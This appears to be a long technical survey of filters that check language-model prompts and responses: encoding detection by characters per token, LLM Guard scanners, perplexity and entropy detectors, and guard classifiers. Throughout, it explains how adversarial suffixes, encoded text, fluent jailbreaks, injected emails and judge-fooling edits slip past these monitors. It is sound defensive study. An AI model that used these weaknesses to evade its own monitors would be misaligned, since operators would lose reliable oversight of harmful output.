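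$$\text{CPT}(x) = \frac{\text{characters in } x}{\text{tokens in } x}$$

One filter flags text that averages fewer characters per token than a set threshold. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With the threshold at 2.92, the filter flags the enciphered version but not the original.

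To set the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: binary, Base64, Caesar cipher, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
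| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings (99.6% with GPT-4o's, for instance), most likely because nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts and the four comparisons shared the same ones. Half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, so an overall error of 0.4% means that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them. Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts that they used to measure accuracy. This probably inflates the accuracy only slightly, because they had one number to fit and so many prompts.

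An encoded prompt is often an attempt to get past a filter, but an encoded response may be what the user asked for, such as a Base64 file or the solution to a cipher puzzle. Responses also tend to mix encoded strings with ordinary prose, so an average over the whole response can miss them. At the rates in the speech example, about 70% of a response's tokens would have to be encoded before its average fell below 2.92.

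Zychlinski and Kainan handle mixed text by sliding a short window along it, five tokens wide in their example. This multiplies the chances of a false alarm on a long response. A 600-token answer contains 120 non-overlapping windows of that size. If 0.1% of ordinary windows fell below the threshold, independently of each other, the filter would flag about 11% of harmless answers of that length.

The average token length of a response also depends on which tokens are counted. The tokenizer always splits the same prompt text in the same way, but a model can generate the same text from different tokens. If it spells a word in fragments, the average falls even though the text is unchanged. Running the decoded response through the tokenizer again removes this difference and takes very little compute.

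### A scanner pipeline

LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, combines many such checks. It has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for responses, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Its last release was in May 2025. The code has been read-only since July 9, 2026, according to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a vendor's guide to moving away from the toolkit. LLM Guard still runs, but nobody maintains it, so it is now more useful as an example than as a choice for a new product.

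A developer picks scanners and puts them in a list. These five act on responses:

| Scanner | How it decides | Can it redact? |
|---|---|---|
| BanSubstrings | Looks for listed strings, anywhere or as whole words | Yes |
| Sensitive | Finds names, email addresses and custom patterns | Yes |
| MaliciousURLs | Scores each link with a classifier; example threshold 0.7 | No |
| Gibberish | Classifies English text as meaningful or nonsense | No |
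| Toxicity | Scores each sentence or the whole text; default threshold 0.5 | No |

A scanner returns the text with any redactions, a true-or-false verdict and a risk score, as the code in Protect AI's *Ban Substrings Scanner* shows. The score is normally between 0 for no risk and 1 for high risk. The function that runs a list of scanners returns the final text and each scanner's verdict and score. The toolkit's demonstration app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, marks a response as valid only if it passes every scanner.

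The developer also sets the order of the scanners. In a code sample for prompts, Protect AI runs them in a loop, and each one receives the previous scanner's output. An early redaction can therefore change the text that a later classifier receives. It makes sense to put fast string searches first, especially with the "fail fast" option, which stops at the first failure. The remaining scanners then never run, so the application must not display the text of a failed response, which they might have redacted.

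The classifiers account for most of the delay. On an ordinary cloud server, the average times were 95 milliseconds in Protect AI's *Sensitive Scanner*, 100 in its *Toxicity Scanner* and 121 for the link scanner. Run one after another, the three would add about a third of a second. On a graphics processor with optimised models, the same three take about 35 milliseconds. The test texts were short, so real responses would take longer.

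The toolkit's secrets scanner covers only prompts. Developers who want to find passwords or keys in responses have to write their own patterns or use other software. Bifrost's *Secrets Detection* describes a service that applies one set of rules to prompts, responses or both, and can report, block or redact what it finds.

Redaction can also fail unnoticed. The May 2025 release fixed a bug that made the banned-string and pattern scanners redact only the first occurrence of a match. If a name appeared twice, the second instance would have stayed visible in text that looked redacted.

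Streaming also complicates filtering, because a banned string can begin in one piece of text and end in the next. The software can hold back any ending that might be the start of a banned string until the following characters show whether it is. The guardrails software described in OpenAI's *Streaming output*, like NVIDIA's, shows streamed text before the checks have finished.

### False alarms

Exact matching can flag harmless text. If an operator bans the string "ricin", the name of a poison, a filter that searches for it anywhere in the text also flags "pricing" and "ricinoleic acid", the main fatty acid in castor oil. Matching only whole words avoids both mistakes but still flags a page on how doctors treat ricin poisoning.

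Code, mathematics and chemistry contain strings that look unusual by the measures above. A 40-character identifier for a version of a program looks much like a secret key. The expression "Δx" mixes Greek and Latin letters. Many tokenizers split numbers into groups of at most three digits, so 3.14159 becomes "3", ".", "141" and "59". That averages 1.75 characters per token, well below every threshold in Broken-Token, and a whole page of calculations could also fall below the threshold. Long chemical names often break into short fragments too. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test code, chemistry or mathematics separately, so their estimate of 0.4–1.2% is weak evidence about a coding assistant.

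LLM Guard has had similar trouble, though its history doesn't include false-alarm rates. Its developers changed the code scanners twice to reduce false alarms, fixed false alarms in the link scanner and raised the gibberish scanner's threshold. Protect AI said at the time that they had added the gibberish scanner after models from OpenAI and Google produced incoherent replies. Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* describes an English-only classifier. The prompt version uses the same model, and its documentation, also titled *Gibberish Scanner*, warns that it "sometimes overtriggers on valid text".

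The characters-per-token statistic works worst for languages without an alphabet of separate letters. In Zychlinski and Kainan's tests, it became much worse at telling encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. They therefore run a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which breaks most Chinese characters into several tokens. It splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens, which yield at least six characters when decoded one at a time. For English, the decoded and original lengths are equal. If the ratio of decoded to original length is above one, the filter treats the text as Chinese or Arabic and doesn't flag it. The filter then has no test for encoded text in those languages, which Zychlinski and Kainan left out for lack of evidence that such attacks work.

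## Perplexity thresholds

Characters per token is a rough measure of how unusual a text is. A language model provides a finer measure because it assigns a probability to every token. Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number, and a perplexity threshold rejects text that scores too high. Most research on these filters concerns prompts, and only part of it applies to the guarded model's own output.

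### Computing perplexity

For a text of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. If the first probability drops to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 15.9. One very improbable token can therefore dominate the score of a short text. In a text of 200 tokens, the same drop would raise the perplexity by only about 3%.

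Perplexity is 1 when the model predicted every token with certainty, and it has no upper limit. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama 1. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), any useful model must score below this baseline.

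*Mirostat* (2020), a paper on controlling the perplexity of generated text, calls $-\log P$ the surprise of a token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. Some papers report the average surprise instead of perplexity, so a perplexity threshold of 1,000 can also appear as about 6.9 (with natural logarithms) or 10 (in bits).

### Filters for prompts

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published software that searches for strings of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, make a chat model more likely to comply. The strings it found looked like gibberish, and two groups soon tried to detect them by their perplexity.

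In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure the perplexity of 1,407 attack prompts they had generated and about 175,000 ordinary prompts they had collected. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

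Attack prompts are long, because the attack string is added to a complete request, while many of the very improbable ordinary prompts were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and token count. They compared it with fixed perplexity thresholds by F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. On machine-generated attacks, a threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6%, and the classifier scored 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 such attacks in the test set. These scores imply that the threshold of 400 wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, and the classifier only about one in 26,000.

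In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) measured perplexity with the model being guarded. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before any attack string was added. Across five chat models, the filter caught at least 99% of the attack prompts.

It also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, though the rate differed widely between models, at 2.7% for Falcon and 11.1% for Vicuna. The AdvBench requests are probably a poor guide to ordinary traffic, since they are all plain English sentences of similar length. Jain and colleagues judged that losing about one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

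### Windows

Jain and colleagues also scored prompts in windows of 10 tokens, because an average over a whole text can hide a short improbable string. Suppose a text has 190 tokens at a perplexity of 8 and 10 tokens at 1,000. Over the whole text, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(\frac{190\ln 8 + 10\ln 1000}{200}\right) \approx 10$$

which looks ordinary. A 10-token window that covers the string shows 1,000.

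A window gives the string's full score only if it lines up with the string. Jain and colleagues cut the text into consecutive chunks, so half the string can fall into one chunk and half into the next, in which case each chunk scores only $\sqrt{8 \times 1000} \approx 89$. Sliding the window one token at a time avoids this problem and reuses the same token probabilities, so it needs no further model calls.

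A windowed filter flags more harmless text unless the operator raises the threshold, because a single improbable name or number can push a 10-token window over the limit. In Jain and colleagues' tests, it flagged 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, ranging from 2.5% for ChatGLM to 16.2% for Guanaco.

In return, the windowed filter was harder to evade. When the attack software also optimised for low perplexity, its prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and by then the added strings had lost most of their effect. This result depended on the search software of 2023, and newer programs can produce fluent strings that still work.

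### Scoring a model's own output

Unlike a prompt, a response consists of tokens that the guarded model chose according to their probability, so probable tokens appear often and improbable ones rarely. The entropy of a distribution is defined as the expected surprise of a token drawn from it. Over a long response, unusually high and low surprises largely cancel out, so the average surprise is close to the average entropy.

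Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove this for any language model whose token probabilities have a lower limit. If $\ell_N$ is the average surprise of the first $N$ tokens and $h_N$ is the average entropy of the distributions they came from, then for any $\epsilon > 0$

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} \Pr\left(|\ell_N - h_N| > \epsilon\right) = 0$$

The proof doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, which they clearly aren't.

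The gap shrinks with the square root of the length. If the surprise at each step has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$ bits. With an average entropy of 2 bits, a threshold three standard deviations higher is 2.3 bits, a perplexity of 4.9 instead of the expected 4. By a general inequality that Mudireddy and colleagues apply to this case, at most one in nine of the model's own responses can exceed this threshold. The real share is probably much smaller.

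In experiments, text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within two standard deviations of its average entropy. When Llama 3.1 8B scored a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT, both scores were several standard deviations above the average entropy.

Self-scoring can therefore detect text that the model would not have chosen, such as opening words that a developer supplied or tokens that masking forced into the response. An unpredictable key or encoded string can also exceed a fixed threshold. A test that compares surprise with entropy would miss such a string if the model sampled it, because the entropy is high too.

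Self-scoring is much worse at detecting steering through the prompt. Such steering makes the text the attacker wants more probable, so the better it works, the lower the perplexity of the response under the same prompt.

The scorer also needs to use the same settings as the sampler. For example, if three possible tokens have logits of 3, 2 and 0, text sampled and scored at temperature 1 has an average perplexity of about 2.0. If the software samples at temperature 2 but still scores at temperature 1, the average rises to about 2.8, even though nobody has tampered with the text.

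### Other scorers and missing requests

An operator can have a second model score the response. This is necessary when a provider doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. On average, a second model finds the text at least as surprising as the model that wrote it. For example, one model might choose between two tokens with equal probability, which gives a perplexity of 2. If a second model assigns them 90% and 10%, it scores a long text from the first at

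$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1}} \approx 3.3$$

The scorer can be small. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, needs less than 1 GB of memory and runs on an ordinary processor. A lookup table of short token sequences needs even less computation, and Zychlinski and Kainan report that Boreiko and colleagues used one to score prompts. But a small scorer also assigns high perplexity to much legitimate text, such as specialist terms or a language that was rare in its training data. The operator then has to set a higher threshold, which lets more unusual text through.

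An operator must also decide whether to include the request in the scorer's context. Suppose a user asks a model to repeat a random 20-character code. With the request in context, the code is easy to predict and its perplexity is close to 1, but without the request it is highly improbable. An operator who wants to catch copied passwords should therefore leave the request out.

Leaving out the prompt makes some ordinary answers look improbable, though. "Ouagadougou" is the expected reply to a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, but it is improbable as a text on its own. The first token of a normal sentence also tends to have high perplexity when nothing precedes it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, found that their detector often flagged the first token by mistake, so they excluded it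 from the score.

Computing both scores gives more information. The difference in average surprise,

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

measures how much the context $c$ explains the response $w$. It is large for copied text and small for text that the model could have written without the request. But a large difference also occurs when a model correctly quotes a document that the user asked about, so it cannot serve as a sign of harm. Mudireddy and colleagues kept the prompt in context throughout, so their findings apply only to the score with the request.

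### A test on responses

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, tested a perplexity filter on responses altered to get a higher grade from a judge, a language model that rates other models' answers. The filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the unaltered responses. Sixteen annotators, who knew about the possible changes, also tried to identify the altered responses in a sample of 400.

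| Change | Filter flagged | Annotators flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase found by automated search | 96% | 97% |
| Polished second version added | 34% | 95% |
| Invented book citation added | 12% | 96% |
| Tuned instructions given to the model | 10% | 14% |
| Longer version of the answer | 9% | 49% |
| Claim that most people rate the answer highly | 7% | 100% |
| No change | At most 5% | 12% |

The filter caught the searched-for phrase, which was improbable text, but missed most of the fluent changes, several of which were obvious to people. Every annotator who saw the claim about high ratings recognised it, but the filter flagged it barely more often than an unaltered response.

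The tuned instructions most closely resemble steering through a prompt, because the model wrote the whole response itself. They were also the most effective method, raising one model's average grade from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10, while the searched-for phrase raised it only to 7.41. The filter caught the phrase almost every time but flagged the tuned instructions only 10% of the time. The experiment concerned inflated grades, so it is indirect evidence about harmful content, but a filter that uses only probabilities has no obvious reason to do better there.

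### Text that is too probable

An operator can also set a minimum perplexity, because very low values are unusual too. Repetition can cause them. When a model keeps repeating a phrase with a probability of 0.98 per token, the perplexity of that passage is about 1.02. A check for long passages with perplexity close to 1 can therefore stop a runaway response before it reaches the length limit.

Memorised text is another cause of low perplexity. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, explains that a model tested on its own training data could reach a perplexity close to 1. For example, Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's distributions had an average entropy of only 0.11 bits on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*. The model's average surprise was even lower, so its perplexity was below about 1.08. The excerpt was more predictable than text the model had sampled itself.

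A model can memorise a passage and still not reproduce it in full. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, a sampled response has a 37% chance of following the original for 100 tokens. Greedy decoding removes this randomness and follows the original as long as the correct token remains the most probable.

Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of copying. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared 50-character snippets that also appear in a large collection of web text with snippets that don't. The matching snippets had lower perplexity on average, but the lowest scores among human-written snippets came from rows of underscores. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, searched a model's training data for long, highly probable passages from its output and found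 no match for a substantial share of them.

An operator who worries about copyright can use low perplexity to select passages for comparison with a database of protected works. If the operator computes perplexity with the request in context, the check will also select quotations from the user's own document.

### Finding improbable runs

A fixed window works best when the suspicious string is about as long as the window. Two later methods, both built for prompts, instead use the text itself to locate where a suspicious passage begins and ends.

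Hu and colleagues label each token as normal ($c_i = 0$) or suspicious ($c_i = 1$). They compare its probability under a language model, $p_{0,i}$, with the probability $p_{1,i}$ that it would have if someone had picked a printable token at random. The best labels minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i \log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

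The first sum favours the explanation that makes each token more probable. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ every time the label changes, which discourages isolated flags. The third sets how readily the method labels tokens as suspicious overall.

Suppose there are 10,000 printable tokens, $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = 0$. A token to which the language model gives a probability of one in a million is 100 times more likely under a uniform random choice, so labelling it suspicious reduces the total penalty by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Switching to "suspicious" and back adds 40, so the method doesn't flag a single such token in mid-text. Nine in a row are enough, because labelling them all suspicious reduces the penalty by 41.4. At the end of a text only one switch is needed, so five tokens are enough.

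The software finds the best labels in one pass forward through the tokens and one back. For each token, it stores the lowest objective value so far if that token is normal and the lowest if it is suspicious. A variant sums over all possible labellings, which gives each token a probability of belonging to a suspicious run.

Hu and colleagues presented the method at an ICLR workshop in 2025. They tested it on 107 attack prompts and 107 ordinary requests, and it classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models. With the smallest GPT-2, after the team had tuned the settings, the flagged tokens overlapped with the real attack strings by about 95%. The overlap was over 99% with the larger Llama 2 models.

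The perfect score is weak evidence of performance on ordinary traffic. With no false alarms in 107 requests, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. These requests were also plain sentences, without the code and foreign-language text that caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas.

### Detecting a change in entropy

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, ICML 2026) describes a method that looks for a lasting change in the model's uncertainty. The method first computes the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come before each user message. The median of these entropies, $\hat\mu$, is the baseline. The normal spread, $\hat\sigma$, is the median distance from the baseline multiplied by 1.4826.

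It then converts the entropy $H_t$ at each token of the user's message into a standard score and adds the scores up, never letting the total fall below zero:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The constant $k$ sets how much of a rise to ignore, and the main experiments set it to zero. After an isolated spike in entropy, lower scores soon bring $W_t$ back down, while a lasting rise accumulates.

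For example, let the baseline be 2, the spread 1 and the threshold 4. Six tokens with entropies of 3, 0.5, 3, 3.5, 3 and 3.5 have standard scores of 1, −1.5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 1.5. The running total is 1, 0, 1, 2.5, 3.5 and 5, so it passes the threshold and raises the alarm at the sixth token. The total was last zero at the second token, so the method places the start of the suspicious passage at the third. In the actual experiments, the threshold for LLaMA-2-7B was 43.9.

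The test set had 1,012 attack prompts, many with fluent strings, and 1,012 harmless prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks, so whole-prompt perplexity performed about the same as guessing. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, was 0.46–0.51. The table compares the new method with the best window size for each model.

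| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy change, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy change, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The new method also located the attack strings well. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off an alarm were attacks in which the alarm came inside the added string, and the other 20.4% were harmless. With windowed perplexity, the alarm came inside an added string for 17–46% of the flagged prompts, depending on the window. Together with the F1 score, the 20.4% figure implies that the new method wrongly flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 42% for the best window. Both rates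 are too high for blocking, although the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult.

The gain came mainly from accumulating evidence. Accumulating each token's surprise instead of entropy raised F1 on LLaMA-2-7B from 0.82 to 0.87, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

They also used the detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a guard classifier from Meta. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 34% of those to the second, without lowering F1. However, all the attacks in this stream had added strings. A harmful request in plain words might not cause a lasting change in entropy, so Llama Guard might never receive it.

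The method would need adapting for responses, because high entropy is normal when a model starts a story or chooses among several good answers. It might be better to accumulate each token's surprise minus the entropy of the model's prediction for that token. This difference averages zero when the model samples its own text and rises when the tokens come from another source. It would still not detect steering through the prompt.

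Some detectors use the response to identify adversarial prompts. SENTRY, which Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues describe in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, measures the entropy of the model's output and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning. The score doesn't show whether the response itself is harmful.

### Fluent harmful text

The main weakness of all these methods is that harmful text can be ordinary prose, so instructions for making a poison can be as predictable, word by word, as a cake recipe.

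Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in its test set. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. Their total of 3,000 records without a detection counts each prompt once for each of the five thresholds on each of six models. Of those records, 346 were successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks scored at or below the range of harmless prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged most harmless prompts.

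The same pattern holds for third-party text. Google DeepMind tested perplexity filtering on emails that an assistant retrieves, which may contain planted instructions. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

Even some automated attacks hardly change perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one such attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 texts and the average in 9. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary texts that any single threshold would have produced many errors. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter could be useful alongside other defences but is not practical on its own.

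Despite these objections, a perplexity threshold can still be useful because it removes a class of output that other checks handle badly. A guard classifier may be unable to read an encoded passage, and a machine-optimised string can mislead it. In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, the perplexity filter caught 96% of the responses containing a phrase designed to mislead the judge, which is similar to a guard classifier in that it is a language model that evaluates responses. A threshold also reduces the number of different texts that can pass, although that number remains enormous.

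This is a good argument for adding a perplexity check to a guard classifier, especially since the self-scoring version uses probabilities that the model has already computed. It is a weak argument for blocking on perplexity alone, because at the 5% false-positive rate in Alazraki and colleagues' test, a service that sends 100,000 harmless responses a day would block 5,000 of them. If it sent those 5,000 for a closer check instead, most users would notice only a short delay. The guard should still check responses with normal perplexity, because fluent harmful text will be among them.

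## Guard classifiers that read the finished response

Unlike a perplexity filter, a guard classifier can in principle recognise fluent harmful text, because it classifies text by its meaning. Most guards are language models, and many run only after the response is complete.

### One classification

A guard's input is one long text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists the parts of this text for Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards from Alibaba's Qwen team: the task, the safety policy, the harm categories, a definition of refusal, the conversation to judge and the format for the answer. The guard generates its verdict by continuing the text, as any language model would. The verdict consists of a safety label, a harm category where one applies, and a line indicating whether the response is a refusal.

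WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, labels whether a request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Suppose a user asks for a message that will frighten a former partner, and the model refuses. The correct labels are a harmful request, a refusal, and a harmless response. If the model had written the message, only the last two labels would change. An output check should act only on the label for harm in the response.

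The verdict depends on token probabilities, so an operator who runs the guard can also get a probability from it. Applying the softmax to only the scores of the tokens "unsafe" and "safe" gives the probability of "unsafe". If "unsafe" scores 2 and "safe" scores 0.5, that probability is about 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this response, but a threshold of 0.9 would let it through. Other guards, including HaloGuard 2.0, have a small output layer that produces the probability directly.

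Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. *PolicyMem* (2026) gives GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Reasoning as examples. The reasoning takes extra tokens and time on every response.

The guard reads the response as part of its own context, so the response can also steer the guard. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* reproduces a policy that tells the guard to classify the message and never follow instructions inside it. This is sensible, but the policy is itself an instruction that a model may fail to follow.

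### Fine-tuned guards, written policies and hosted services

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) is a language model fine-tuned to judge both requests and responses against a list of risks. Later guard classifiers followed its design. WildGuard also judges whether a response is a refusal. ShieldGemma, which Google released in 2024, judges a text against a guideline supplied with the text, and its documentation covers four kinds of harm.

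A guard trained on one policy tends to keep applying it when given another. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a study of guards for user-defined policies, Qwen3Guard received each new policy in its context but still sorted harms into its own fixed categories. Llama Guard 4 also applies its own policy by default. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced that policy with the social network Bluesky's by passing new category names and definitions through the software that ran the model.

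Several newer guards are trained to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy as its system prompt and reasons about the text before classifying it. The policy Artificial Analysis wrote for it defines three terms (a request for harm, a harmful depiction and a benign mention), lists nine kinds of violation and gives six labelled examples. It covers only user messages. A policy for responses would have to define harmful content instead of requests for harm, since a model's replies rarely contain requests.

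Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard from 2026, takes a policy, a question and a document as input. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* applied the Bluesky policy by running the guard ten times on each post, once for each harm label. If every score was below the default threshold of 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it got the label with the highest score. An operator who needs to know the category therefore has to run ten classifications per post.

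An operator can also give a written policy to a general model instead of using a specialised guard. A different paper also called *AdaGuard* (2026) compared the two approaches on policies that vary from case to case. Google's general model Gemma-4-26B reached an F1 of 88.8, while the best specialised guard reached 88.2 with only 4 billion parameters. The general model is far larger, which makes it more expensive to run on every response.

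*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that spotting misuse is a capability like any other, so stronger general models can take over the job. Anthropic's practice partly fits this view. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company's production classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, and it can run several at once, each for a particular kind of harm.

With a hosted moderation service, the developer sends a text and receives the provider's judgement. Developers using OpenAI's service don't have to write a policy or run their own hardware, but they can't change its categories and can only choose how to act on the scores. The text also has to leave the developer's systems, which some companies can't allow.

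New kinds of harm are a problem for all of these approaches. Retraining a guard takes time, and rewriting its policy can change its verdicts on old cases. *PolicyMem* describes an alternative called Class-RAG, which looks up similar examples or policy passages in a library while it classifies a text. The operator can respond to a new risk by adding to the library.

### Harm categories and training data

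Guard classifiers differ greatly in how many categories of harm they use. Qwen3Guard has eight for responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. A ninth, jailbreaks, applies only to requests. One of NVIDIA's guards has 23 categories, and HaloGuard 2.0 has 490, grouped under 46 policies.

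The boundaries of the categories matter more than their number. NVIDIA's list includes profanity, while Lenin and colleagues count a rude response as safe if it doesn't help anyone do harm. Qwen3Guard's political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. On the Qwen team's Chinese test set for such topics, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 90.3 on responses, compared with 28.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 17.7 for WildGuard. Those two guards were trained on other policies, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they interpret text.

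To train Qwen3Guard, the team collected more than 1.19 million examples, 58.8% of them responses. They divided the policy into fine-grained topics, wrote a few starting prompts for each and had language models generate more. Some prompts had to contain particular keywords, such as "TNT" or "black powder". Others came in pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

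Harmful responses were harder to collect because chat models usually refuse, so the team generated them with base models, which have had no safety training. They also collected the written reasoning of several reasoning models. Various Qwen models then voted on the labels, with a small set of human labels as a reference, and the votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on human-labelled examples. Machine translation extended the collection to 15 more languages.

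This process is fast, but the guard learns to classify text the way the models that labelled its data did. The Qwen team tried to remove labelling errors by splitting the data in two and using models trained on one half to correct the labels in the other. This raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on responses by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

### A label for disputed cases

Some texts are safe under one reasonable policy and unsafe under another. A love scene between adults might suit a fiction app but not a homework helper. Qwen3Guard labels such texts "controversial". The operator treats them as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

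The team had few human examples of controversial texts, so they created the label from disagreement between models. They had noticed that a guard becomes more permissive if its training data contains more safe examples. They therefore split the data into halves and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't seen. If the permissive guard called a text safe and the strict one called it unsafe, the text became controversial. (The technical report mixes up the two guards at one point, but this direction follows from its own experiment.)

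The choice of mode matters more for requests than for responses. With the 4-billion-parameter guard, F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, is 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, whose labels follow a stricter policy, strict mode scores higher, at 90.8 against 76.3. On responses the gap is at most 5.3 points on the English datasets and 6.2 on the Chinese set of political topics. The Qwen team suspect that the makers of some datasets tolerate a borderline request because the model may still answer it safely, while others prefer to block it before the model answers. That reason for tolerance doesn't apply to a finished response.

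The headline averages in the Qwen3Guard report use whichever mode scored better on each dataset. On requests, this gives the 4-billion-parameter guard an average of 89.3, although neither mode alone averages more than 86.2. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which dataset the next request will resemble. On responses, choosing the better mode for each dataset adds only about 0.1 points.

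### Scores on finished responses

Most recent papers test response guards on the same six English datasets. HarmBench contains language models' answers to harmful requests. SafeRLHF and BeaverTails consist of questions and answers with human safety labels, and Aegis 2.0 follows NVIDIA's list of harms. WildGuardTest and XSTest-Response contain mostly safe responses, many of them to requests that are harmful or sound harmful.

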